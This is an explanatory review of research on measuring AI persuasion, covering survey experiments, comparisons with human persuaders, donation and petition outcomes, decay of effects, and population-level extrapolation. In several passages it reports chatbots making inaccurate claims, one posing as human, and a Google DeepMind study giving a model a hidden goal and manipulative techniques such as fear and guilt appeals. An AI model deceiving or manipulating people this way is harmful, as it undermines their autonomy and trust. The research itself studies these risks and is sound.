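# Measuring AI persuasion outside the laboratory under ethical limits on field experiments

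## What it means to measure persuasion by AI

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, intend or do. It mostly involves large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write an argument on almost any subject and then answer a reader's objections. Campaigns, charities, advertisers and scammers can all use them this way, and researchers are running a fast-growing number of experiments to measure how well it works. Most of these experiments take place in online surveys, with paid participants who have consented. It is much harder to learn whether the same effects occur in everyday life, partly for statistical reasons and partly for ethical ones.

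Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, define persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence other people's beliefs, attitudes or behavioural intentions through communication. Under this definition, an attempt counts as persuasion even if it fails, as attempts often do. Experiments measure the persuasive effect, which is the difference an attempt causes in the attitude or behaviour of its recipient (the persuadee), compared with what would have happened without it.

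### A comparison with something nobody can see

Most of the difficulty in measuring persuasion comes from having to know what would have happened without the conversation. Suppose a woman talks with a chatbot about rent control for ten minutes and supports it afterwards. To know what the conversation did, a researcher would need to compare her opinion with the one she would have held at the same moment without the conversation. Only one of these opinions can be observed, a problem that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his notation, the causal effect is $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$, where $Y_t(u)$ is the response of person $u$ after the treatment $t$ and $Y_c(u)$ is the same person's response under the control condition $c$.

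One way around the problem is to assume that nothing would have changed without the intervention. People make this assumption when they flick a switch and conclude that it turned on the light. A researcher who asks for people's opinions before and after a conversation, and treats the change as the conversation's effect, makes the same assumption, but it is much less reliable for opinions. People reconsider a question because someone has asked it, or they put a slightly different number on the same vague feeling.

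The other way is to estimate an average effect instead of an individual one. Holland writes the average causal effect as $T = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$, where $E$ is the mean over a population. We can estimate the first mean from one group of people and the second from another, provided that the groups are alike in everything except the treatment. Random assignment makes them alike because it doesn't depend on age, party, stubbornness or any other trait. In large groups these traits even out, including those that nobody thought to measure.

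In an invented example, a thousand people rate their agreement with "the city should cap rents" from 0 to 100. A coin toss assigns each person to either a chatbot instructed to argue for the cap or one that talks about gardening. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

| Group | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the cap | 48 | 57 | +9 |
| Chatbot talks about gardening | 48 | 50 | +2 |

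The persuasive effect is 9 − 2 = 7 percentage points (pp), where one point is one unit on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the gardening group, the researcher would have reported an effect of 9 pp. The 7 pp is an average, and it would be the same if everyone moved by 7 points or if one person in ten moved by 70 and the rest didn't move.

The gardening group is an active control, a comparison group that has a similar interaction without the persuasion, so the measured difference excludes any effect of chatting with a machine. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used an active control in which participants chatted with an OpenAI model about a neutral, non-political topic. Other comparisons are just as legitimate but give different results, so a figure for AI's persuasive effect means little unless the reader knows what the control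 group did. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin, 2026) compares this to medicine, where the same drug can look useful against a placebo and useless against the existing treatment. On Tappin's reading of the research, the effect of recent chatbots is consistently large compared with no persuasion and smaller compared with a static text. He finds mixed evidence on whether chatbots are more persuasive than video advertisements.

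When the outcome is a yes or no, researchers can report the same result as two quite different numbers. Suppose 40% of people would sign a petition without a conversation and 52% would sign after one. The effect is 12 percentage points. But the 40% would have signed anyway, so they could not have been persuaded to. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, therefore define a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who act after persuasion among those who would not have acted without it. Here that is (0.52 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 20%. The formula requires that the conversation puts nobody off signing, which researchers have to assume.

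Jun and Lee consider real media, where exposure is usually not randomly assigned. People choose whether to watch Fox News, and that choice is related to their politics, so simply comparing viewers with non-viewers mixes the channel's influence with the opinions its viewers already had. Randomising access only partly helps, because a researcher can give away newspaper subscriptions at random and still not know who reads the paper.

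### What counts as being persuaded

Persuasion studies most often measure a stated attitude, recorded as a number on an agreement scale. Political studies often measure vote intention, which is also self-reported. Some settings provide a public sign that someone changed their mind. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it, a user can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. Researchers can also measure donations and votes. Votes are what campaigns want, but they are the hardest of these outcomes to observe because ballots are secret. One well-known study of Fox News, which Jun and Lee re-examine, used town-level election results.

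Raters' judgements of how persuasive a message seems do not belong on this list, although evaluators have sometimes used them as a measure of persuasion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on such judgements, which they note rarely correlate with the change a message produces.

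The best evidence suggests that AI's effect on people's support for a cause, which is easier to measure, is a poor guide to its effect on whether they act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with British adults about real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and an email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points over an active control. It also raised support for the petition, but the versions of the AI that raised support most were not the ones that raised signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in that experiment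 and 0.05 across fifteen conditions in the first.

Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because with eight data points a measured value of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results for one strategy are stronger evidence. Instructing the chatbot to fill the conversation with information about the issue was among the best ways to shift attitudes but the worst of the eight strategies at producing signatures (16.2 pp, against 23.7 pp for a strategy that combined all the others). All eight worked, though, so this finding is about which strategy works best for which outcome. It gives no reason to think that a chatbot that can change opinions won't change behaviour.

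AI persuasion can affect attitudes and behaviour differently. In the petition experiments, the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not yet support the cause, and the effects on signing among people who already did. A robustness check did not support the explanation that supporters were already at the top of the attitude scale. Changing someone's mind and getting a sympathiser to act seem to be different tasks. Acting also asks more of people than giving a researcher their opinion. Signing a petition brings emails, and donating takes money, though in these studies usually a small bonus from the researchers. A delta is visible to other users, who may think better of someone for conceding a point gracefully. Votes happen on a fixed date, by which time an effect may have faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked politics with an AI, a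 median of ten months later, an initial effect of 12.9 pp had shrunk to 1.9 pp.

### Four questions that sound like one

Discussions of whether "AI can persuade people" tend to slide between four questions, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

Survey experiments are randomised studies in which consenting recruits answer questions before and after a message or conversation. They are well suited to testing whether AI can persuade a person who pays attention, and they have found that it can. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. It moved people's views on immigration by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points remained after five weeks. The control group watched an unrelated video, so the experience of chatting could account for a little of the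 effect, but hardly all of it.

Asking whether AI persuades *better than a human* means comparing two effects, and the answer depends on which human and which year. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies that had appeared by May 2025 and found practically no difference, but that result is now out of date. In later experiments with newer models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than every group of people they tested, including elite competitive debaters, whom it beat by 4.6 pp. Superiority is not quite what most people worry about, though, because an AI's influence also depends on how many people talk to it. A system that only equals a mediocre canvasser could matter a great deal if it holds a million conversations at once.

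An experiment that arranges the encounter between a person and an AI cannot measure how often AI persuades people in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes documented attempts to use AI to change political opinions or to extract money, but finds little systematic evidence that such manipulation is widespread or that it works better than what humans write. According to a figure it cites, around 1% of the social media content flagged as misleading is classified as AI-generated. This figure misses any AI-generated content that people did not flag or did not recognise as machine-written, which is what a competent operation would try to produce.

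*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) takes its title from its term for the persuasive techniques that chatbots use in everyday exchanges when a user has only asked for information or advice. A definition of persuasion that requires a deliberate attempt would exclude these cases, which may well be the most common. The study audits five models in conversations with simulated styles of user response. It can show how often the techniques appear, but not whether they would change what a real user thinks or does.

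The effect of a persuasive message on a population depends on how many people encounter it and how often, as well as on how persuasive it is. Chen and colleagues take from the political scientist John Zaller the point that a voter has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. A survey experiment all but guarantees reception by paying participants. In an invented example from outside the experiment, a chatbot with an effect of 10 pp that reaches one adult in two hundred shifts the average by 0.05 pp, while an advertisement with an effect of 1 pp that reaches half of adults shifts it by 0.5 pp. Tappin argued in an earlier essay, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025), that real content follows a similar pattern, with some of it reaching tens or hundreds of times more people than the typical item but hardly any being tens of times more persuasive.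 An estimate of a chatbot's net effect would also have to subtract the effect of whatever it replaced, since the campaign might otherwise have sent a leaflet or a canvasser to the same people.

Using answers to the first two questions to answer the last two requires external validity, the extent to which a result holds for people, settings and times other than those studied. The direct test would be to run the experiment where people already are, on people who are not expecting one.

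### Why researchers cannot simply go and look

Most of this work must satisfy the rules for research on people before it starts. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, examines the plan. One standard code, the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), requires psychologists to give accurate information about their proposals and to obtain approval first where their institution calls for it. Texas State University's *Research Ethics* reprints the code's research section. Participants normally give informed consent, which means they agree to take part after the researchers have explained what the study involves and what its risks are. Deception means leading participants to believe something false about the study, or withholding what would matter to their decision to take part. In debriefing,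 researchers tell participants afterwards what they did and why, often with the option to withdraw their data. Athabasca University's teaching page *Principle H* says debriefing is meant to increase participants' understanding and to remove any harm the deception may have done.

Consent does not require telling participants everything. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, which an Oxford ethics committee had approved, participants gave consent but were not told whether they were talking with a human debater or an AI model. Chen and colleagues went further and had the chatbot in one group claim to be human, in a study that Yale's human subjects committee had classed as exempt. The claim had no detectable effect on how much people changed their views. Participants in both cases still knew they were in a study, though, and that knowledge may largely explain the gap between a survey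 and ordinary life.

The experimental setting could bias the result in either direction. People paid to sit through a conversation (a median of 14 minutes in the contests with debaters) give it more attention than they would give a stranger online, and some may report a change of mind to be obliging. They also have little to lose, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* points out that being wrong and changing one's beliefs both have more serious consequences in real life. All of this would inflate the effect. But Hölbling and colleagues describe a standard theory, the Persuasion Knowledge Model, on which people who recognise an attempt to persuade them may resist it, and a survey that asks for the same opinion before and after an argument is easy to recognise as such an attempt. Hackenburg and colleagues reply to the worry about obliging answers that politeness is unlikely to explain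 effects lasting for months. That reply is fair for the part of the effect that lasted, about a seventh of the original in their data, but weaker for the rest, which could have been real persuasion that faded or something else.

The obvious way to keep people behaving normally is not to tell them they are in an experiment, but then they have not consented to it. Researchers can debrief them afterward, but by then it is too late to ask permission to try to change their opinions. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on r/changemyview without telling its users.

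## Experiments with consenting participants

Survey experiments on AI persuasion are large by the standards of psychology, and most are similar enough that one description covers them.

### How a standard experiment runs

The largest of these experiments, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in 2025. The researchers recruited British adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant had to pass a short writing test and then read a consent form, which explained that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model. Participants then answered some questions about themselves, rated their agreement with three statements on a randomly selected political issue from 0 to 100, and explained their view in their own words.

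The researchers then randomly assigned participants to groups. The treatment group chatted with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Some others read a single persuasive message. Chats ran for two to ten turns, a turn being one message from each side. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes. Afterward, all participants rated the same statements again and were debriefed.

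Researchers could calculate the persuasive effect from the final ratings alone, but the earlier ones make the estimate much more precise. People arrive with opinions all over the scale, and that spread can hide a shift of a few points. The analysis therefore fits an equation of the form

$$\text{post}_i = \alpha + \tau\,\text{treated}_i + \beta\,\text{pre}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\text{pre}_i$ and $\text{post}_i$ are person $i$'s ratings before and after, $\text{treated}_i$ is 1 in the treatment group and 0 in the control group, and $\tau$ is the persuasive effect. If the two ratings have a correlation of $r$, the adjustment leaves only a fraction $1 - r^2$ of the variance. With an invented correlation of 0.9 that fraction is 19%, which makes the experiment about as precise as one five times larger that asked people only once.

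Some teams add a last step and put the same questions to participants again weeks or months later.

Studies differ in the outcomes they measure as well as in their control groups. An effect of 10 percentage points can mean that the average rating moved by 10 points on the scale, or that 10 more people in every hundred now support the policy.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Across three studies, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 issues with 42,357 different participants. The often-quoted total of 76,977 counts people once for each study they joined. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more.

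Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 percentage points. Differences in post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers assumed were the same size differed by 3.5 percentage points, slightly more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

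The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model, a second AI that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 pp to the 7.3 pp that open-source models achieved without it, and it made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 pp for the leading commercial models. Training the open-source models to imitate successful conversations had no detectable effect on their persuasiveness.

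The chatbots' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Each chatbot received one of eight, seven of which described ways to persuade, while the eighth just told it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the chatbot to fill the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 pp against 8.3 pp for the plain instruction. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the plain instruction: deep canvassing, where the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, and moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values. These techniques may work better for a human than for a chatbot.

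Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. A model with web search checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. On a sample, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims was 62% when the model was instructed to use information and 78% under the other instructions. The researchers combined the most persuasive settings and estimated an effect of 15.9 percentage points, or 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. In those conversations, 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

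The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, but their other analyses gave consistent results. The number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. Models pushed to produce more facts seem to make more false claims because they run short of true ones.

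### Whether personal data helps

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) seemed to confirm a common worry that AI will use what it knows about people to choose the arguments they find hardest to resist. The figures here come from this working paper; a later version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. The researchers had 820 Americans debate either another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, and assigned sides at random. In some debates, one party could see the other's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

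Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had personal details about them had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's side than those who debated a human. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 40 in 100 people had moved towards a human opponent (an invented figure), about 55 in 100 would have moved towards GPT-4. Without the personal details, the odds were 21.3% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, a difference that could easily have been chance. The same information did not detectably help human debaters.

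In 2025, by contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive. They tested three methods, ranging from showing the model what a participant had written about the issue to training a reward model on nine further facts about each person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies.

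The conflict arises partly because the 81.7% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4. Dividing the odds ratio for GPT-4 with the data by the ratio for GPT-4 without it (1.817 / 1.213) gives about 1.5 for the data alone, but this estimate is very imprecise because each of those conditions had only 150 debates. The topics may also matter, since Salvi and colleagues left out questions that people could not discuss without research and data. That would have made facts less useful and perhaps left more room for tailoring.

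The larger study deserves more weight on whether basic personal details make a model more persuasive, and it found that they do, slightly. Neither study gave a model anything like a year of someone's private conversations with a chatbot, so the benefit of much richer data is unknown.

### AI against human persuaders

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues combined 12 comparisons with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Because the studies used different scales, the meta-analysis expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between the two group means divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The average $g$ was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

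The results behind that average varied widely. About 76% of the variation was beyond what chance would produce, so AI probably did better than humans in some settings and worse in others. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. Two measured only how persuasive people judged a message to be. Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically and found that AI did better relative to humans in conversations. But the same analysis found that GPT-3 outperformed GPT-4, which is hard to believe and probably comes from fitting five coefficients to 12 data points.

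A simpler explanation for why later studies found different results is that they tested newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated a 2025 experiment in which chatbots had done no better than human campaign messages, and found that chatbots now did better. Compared with an unrelated video, chatbots raised the share of participants who supported lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points.

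On the minimum wage, a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the human video. The researchers took an estimate from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. This gave an effect of 5.9 percentage points for the human video, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. A second experiment tested the models available in November 2025 and had no human comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least.

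The immigration result is the reliable one, and it is useful to a campaign choosing between an advertisement and a chatbot. It cannot show that AI argues better than a person would, because the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the typical chat had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

The best evidence on how AI compares with human persuaders comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, in which both used the same chat window and had the same time limits. The researchers analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees, held between October 2025 and May 2026, and used a neutral chat as the control. They also made an unusual effort to find human persuaders who might outperform the AI.

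| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation and basic pay | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None; £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Practice in a tournament; £24 an hour | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues; £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research; £30 an hour | 8.3 | 4.6 |
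| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool; £30 an hour | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The selected laypeople had advanced through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they voted on which policies everyone would argue about. Most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, the debaters could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by 1.0 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

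No individual human was more persuasive than the AI either. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same studies. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of humans.

The contest favored the AI in some respects. Human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply or paste in prepared text, although the ban on pasting also stopped them from using an AI themselves. Canvassers also usually talk to people rather than type. The result is about persuading strangers by text, and a canvasser on a doorstep or a friend on the phone might do better.

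### Why more words might mean more persuasion

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the models to a debater's pace and length.

Length was the harder part, because models told to write about 50 words often don't. The researchers solved this by changing the instruction daily. If $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length, $\bar{M}_t$ the model's average so far and $p_t$ the share of the data already in, the target for day $t$ was

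$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t \bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Suppose the debaters average 50 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of the study. The formula gives (50 − 30) / 0.5 = 40, so the model must aim for 40 words in the second half to average 50 overall.

With this handicap, AI only tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 percentage points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Because participants were randomly assigned to the slower version, the experiment gives good evidence that speed and length together account for much of AI's advantage, but it doesn't show which of the two matters more.

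Hackenburg and colleagues argue that persuasiveness depends on the number of factual claims. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed models made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjustment for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and AI was small enough to be due to chance. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was similarly associated with a persuasive effect 0.3 percentage points larger.

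Research on elections provides some independent support for this. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Chen and colleagues report that one comparison used a model that was not allowed to use facts and evidence, and that the results favoured an information-based approach. They point out that such a ban might make a model worse at conversation generally.

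Their own results are the main evidence to the contrary. They gave their chatbots the same instruction that had worked best in 2025 and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude, but it nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were not noticeably more persuasive. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, was the feature most closely associated with persuasion, though a chatbot may make that suggestion mostly to people who are already changing their minds.

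The 2026 contests also suggest that the number of claims does not fully explain persuasion. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, raising their total by 54% to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 but only tied with them. Human debaters may make better use of each claim, or the number of claims may partly be a proxy for something else that comes with long, detailed answers.

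There is good evidence that restricting a model's output makes it less persuasive, but weaker evidence that this is because it states fewer facts. This matters to anyone who hopes that AI persuasion will at least inform people. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied.

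### Donations and other behaviour

In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6. They instructed the model to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Each of the 2,888 participants then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

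A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over a neutral chat, and one with a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1) is more reliable than the ratio of more than three to one, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. AI persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, by 6.0 percentage points, and those who gave after talking to AI also gave more. However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than setting up a monthly payment from a bank account.

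Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, looked at a wider range of behaviour. They work at Google DeepMind, which released some of the results with its Gemini 3 Pro model. They define manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason instead of appealing to it. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, who discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model. Afterwards the participants could, for example, sign a petition or give up some of their bonus to support a cause, invest or try the supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so in the debriefing.

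One version of the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another had the same goal but no such instructions, and a rule against deceiving people. The control group read cards that argued for one side, which is a more demanding comparison than a neutral chat.

Both versions generally outperformed the cards on public policy and investment. On policy, they made people more willing to sign a petition but had no detectable effect on donations. On supplements, neither version had a detectable effect on behaviour, and the one without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% from the version without them, yet the two were about equally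 persuasive. The frequency of manipulative techniques in a model's replies is therefore a poor predictor of how many people it will persuade.

### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from their contests to take a follow-up survey. In the attitude studies, 2,782 people responded, between five and ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3 pp), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead was down to 1.5 pp. The researchers had preregistered the experiments but not this follow-up, so its results deserve slightly more caution.

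The effect faded in the donation study too. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice, and neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

Earlier experiments followed people for shorter periods and found more of the effect intact. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate each month, almost none would be left after ten months (0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001), but the longer study found about 14%. Most of the fading may happen in the first weeks, leaving a small remainder that lasts. This comparison is only suggestive because the two projects used different models and mostly different issues, and the 14% estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 3% to 26%.

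Participants in these studies had one conversation on an issue, or at most a few. None of them talked to the same chatbot about politics every week for a year. Repeated conversations like these could sustain the effects or bore people.

### Who agreed to talk

Groups that were alike at the start can become different if people leave. In the 2026 attitude studies, 4% to 5% of participants left after meeting their partner but before giving a final rating, and in two of the three studies the rate was higher among those who talked with a human. The researchers calculated how much the missing people could have changed the result under unfavourable assumptions. AI kept its lead, which is unsurprising given how few people left.

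The larger selection happened before the draw, as participants joined a research panel, accepted the invitation, consented and showed that they would write properly. Weighting the 2025 sample to match the British population by age, sex and education barely changed the results, and AI's advantage in 2026 was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. Both findings suggest that the results don't depend much on differences that a survey can record. However, Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

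Conversations with AI changed what participants said about political issues and, in some experiments, what they signed or donated. Within the samples, this causal claim is about as secure as any in social science. The experiments cannot measure the effect on people who would have closed the chat window at the first message, because most such people never reached random assignment.

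## From laboratory effects to effects in a population

A chatbot that moves the people it talks to by 12.9 percentage points does not move a country by 12.9 points, because most of the country never talks to it. Getting from one figure to the other takes a multiplication and a subtraction:

$$\Delta = r \times g \times e \times \ell - d$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average change in the population, $r$ is the share of people the persuader reaches, $g$ is the share of those reached who engage, $e$ is the average effect on those who engage, and $\ell$ is the share of that effect that lasts until it matters, for example until polling day. The last term, $d$, is the average change that would have come from whatever the AI displaced.

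Suppose a campaign reaches a tenth of an electorate and a tenth of them hold one conversation with its chatbot, or 1% of the electorate. If the conversations displace no other persuasion and have the 12.9 pp effect found in the 2026 experiments, average opinion moves by 0.01 × 12.9 = 0.129 pp. Months later, when 1.9 pp of the effect remains, the average change is 0.019 pp. These are shifts in average agreement, so they do not mean that 129 people in every 100,000 changed sides.

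The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate. Experiments estimate $e$ for people taking a survey, while a forecast requires its value for people who aren't taking one.

### Why the effect may be smaller outside a survey

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion examines attitude change under enforced exposure. To estimate how this affects results, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a persuasive video's effect in a survey experiment would carry over to a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, with individual answers from 1% to 60%. The median would reduce the 0.129 pp in the example above to 0.018 pp. However, these were guesses about videos, and their sixty-fold range suggests that even experts know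 little about how much of the effect carries over.

A video keeps playing when the viewer's mind wanders, but a conversation with a chatbot continues only if the user replies. Chen and colleagues also bought advertisements on Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, offering people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Users wrote at least one message in 102 conversations but a second in only 73, so more than a quarter of the conversations ended after one user message despite the offer of payment.

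The 73 were 0.9% of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement. At that rate, showing it once to every voter in the country would not reach the 1% assumed in the example. Nobody knows how the chatbot would have affected the other 99%, and the few who accept such an invitation are unlikely to be typical. The value of $e$ in the formula also depends on who engages. In the petition experiments, AI changed attitudes mostly among people who did not yet support the cause. If a campaign's chatbot mainly attracts people who already support the campaign, multiplying take-up by 12.9 pp overstates the change in opinion.

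Some participants may also report a change of mind to please the researchers. A neutral chat cannot correct for this, since people in the control group have no persuader to agree with. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that politeness is not the main explanation. In this experiment, telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI did not make people more aware of the persuasion. If participants were mainly trying to give the desired answer, telling them the chatbot's goal should have increased its effect. The evidence is indirect because pleasing a chatbot is not quite the same as pleasing a researcher.

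It also suggests that openly partisan chatbots will persuade people less than laboratory ones. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, whereas people who get a message from a campaign usually know what the campaign wants.

Participants in these experiments normally heard from one persuader and answered straight away, but in an election the other side replies. If two campaigns have equally persuasive chatbots and one holds 60% of the conversations, the 0.129 pp in the example falls to about 0.026 pp. This assumes that opposing effects simply cancel, leaving only the 20-point difference in conversations, which the experiments did not test. Hackenburg and colleagues add that if both sides can use the best systems, influence could pass to the companies that build them, because those companies can decide which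 positions their models will argue for.

How much decay matters depends on the outcome. Most of an effect on opinion may be gone after ten months, but a vote cast or a signature given the next morning still counts.

### From opinions to actions

In their first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. It also raised the average donation to the organisation behind the petition by 8 pence, or 4.9% of the bonus that participants could give away. Participants could also switch money they had raised to another charity, and those who had talked with the persuasive AI were 11.3 points more likely to leave it where it was. The least secure result was an increase of 2.3 clicks in a tedious task where people could click the screen up to 100 times to earn money for the cause. This increase was no longer statistically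 significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, perhaps because information changes people's minds but does little to get them to sign. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, how much people felt they had learned had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on support for the petition and −0.15 with the effect on signing.

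Another reason may be statistical, since a correlation between two quantities is hard to detect when one of them hardly varies. In the second experiment, the effect on support varied about twelvefold between strategies, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, while the effects on signing all lay within 7.5 percentage points of each other. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude from this narrow range that the main obstacle to using AI to change behaviour may be getting people to engage at all, rather than choosing the right technique.

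A forecaster therefore cannot convert a change in opinion into actions at a fixed rate, and needs a separate estimate of $e$ for each action. The larger estimate for signing is 19.7 pp. If 1% of an electorate of 10 million held such a conversation, those 100,000 conversations would produce 19,700 extra signatures. This figure still needs the deduction for captive attention, but not the one for decay.

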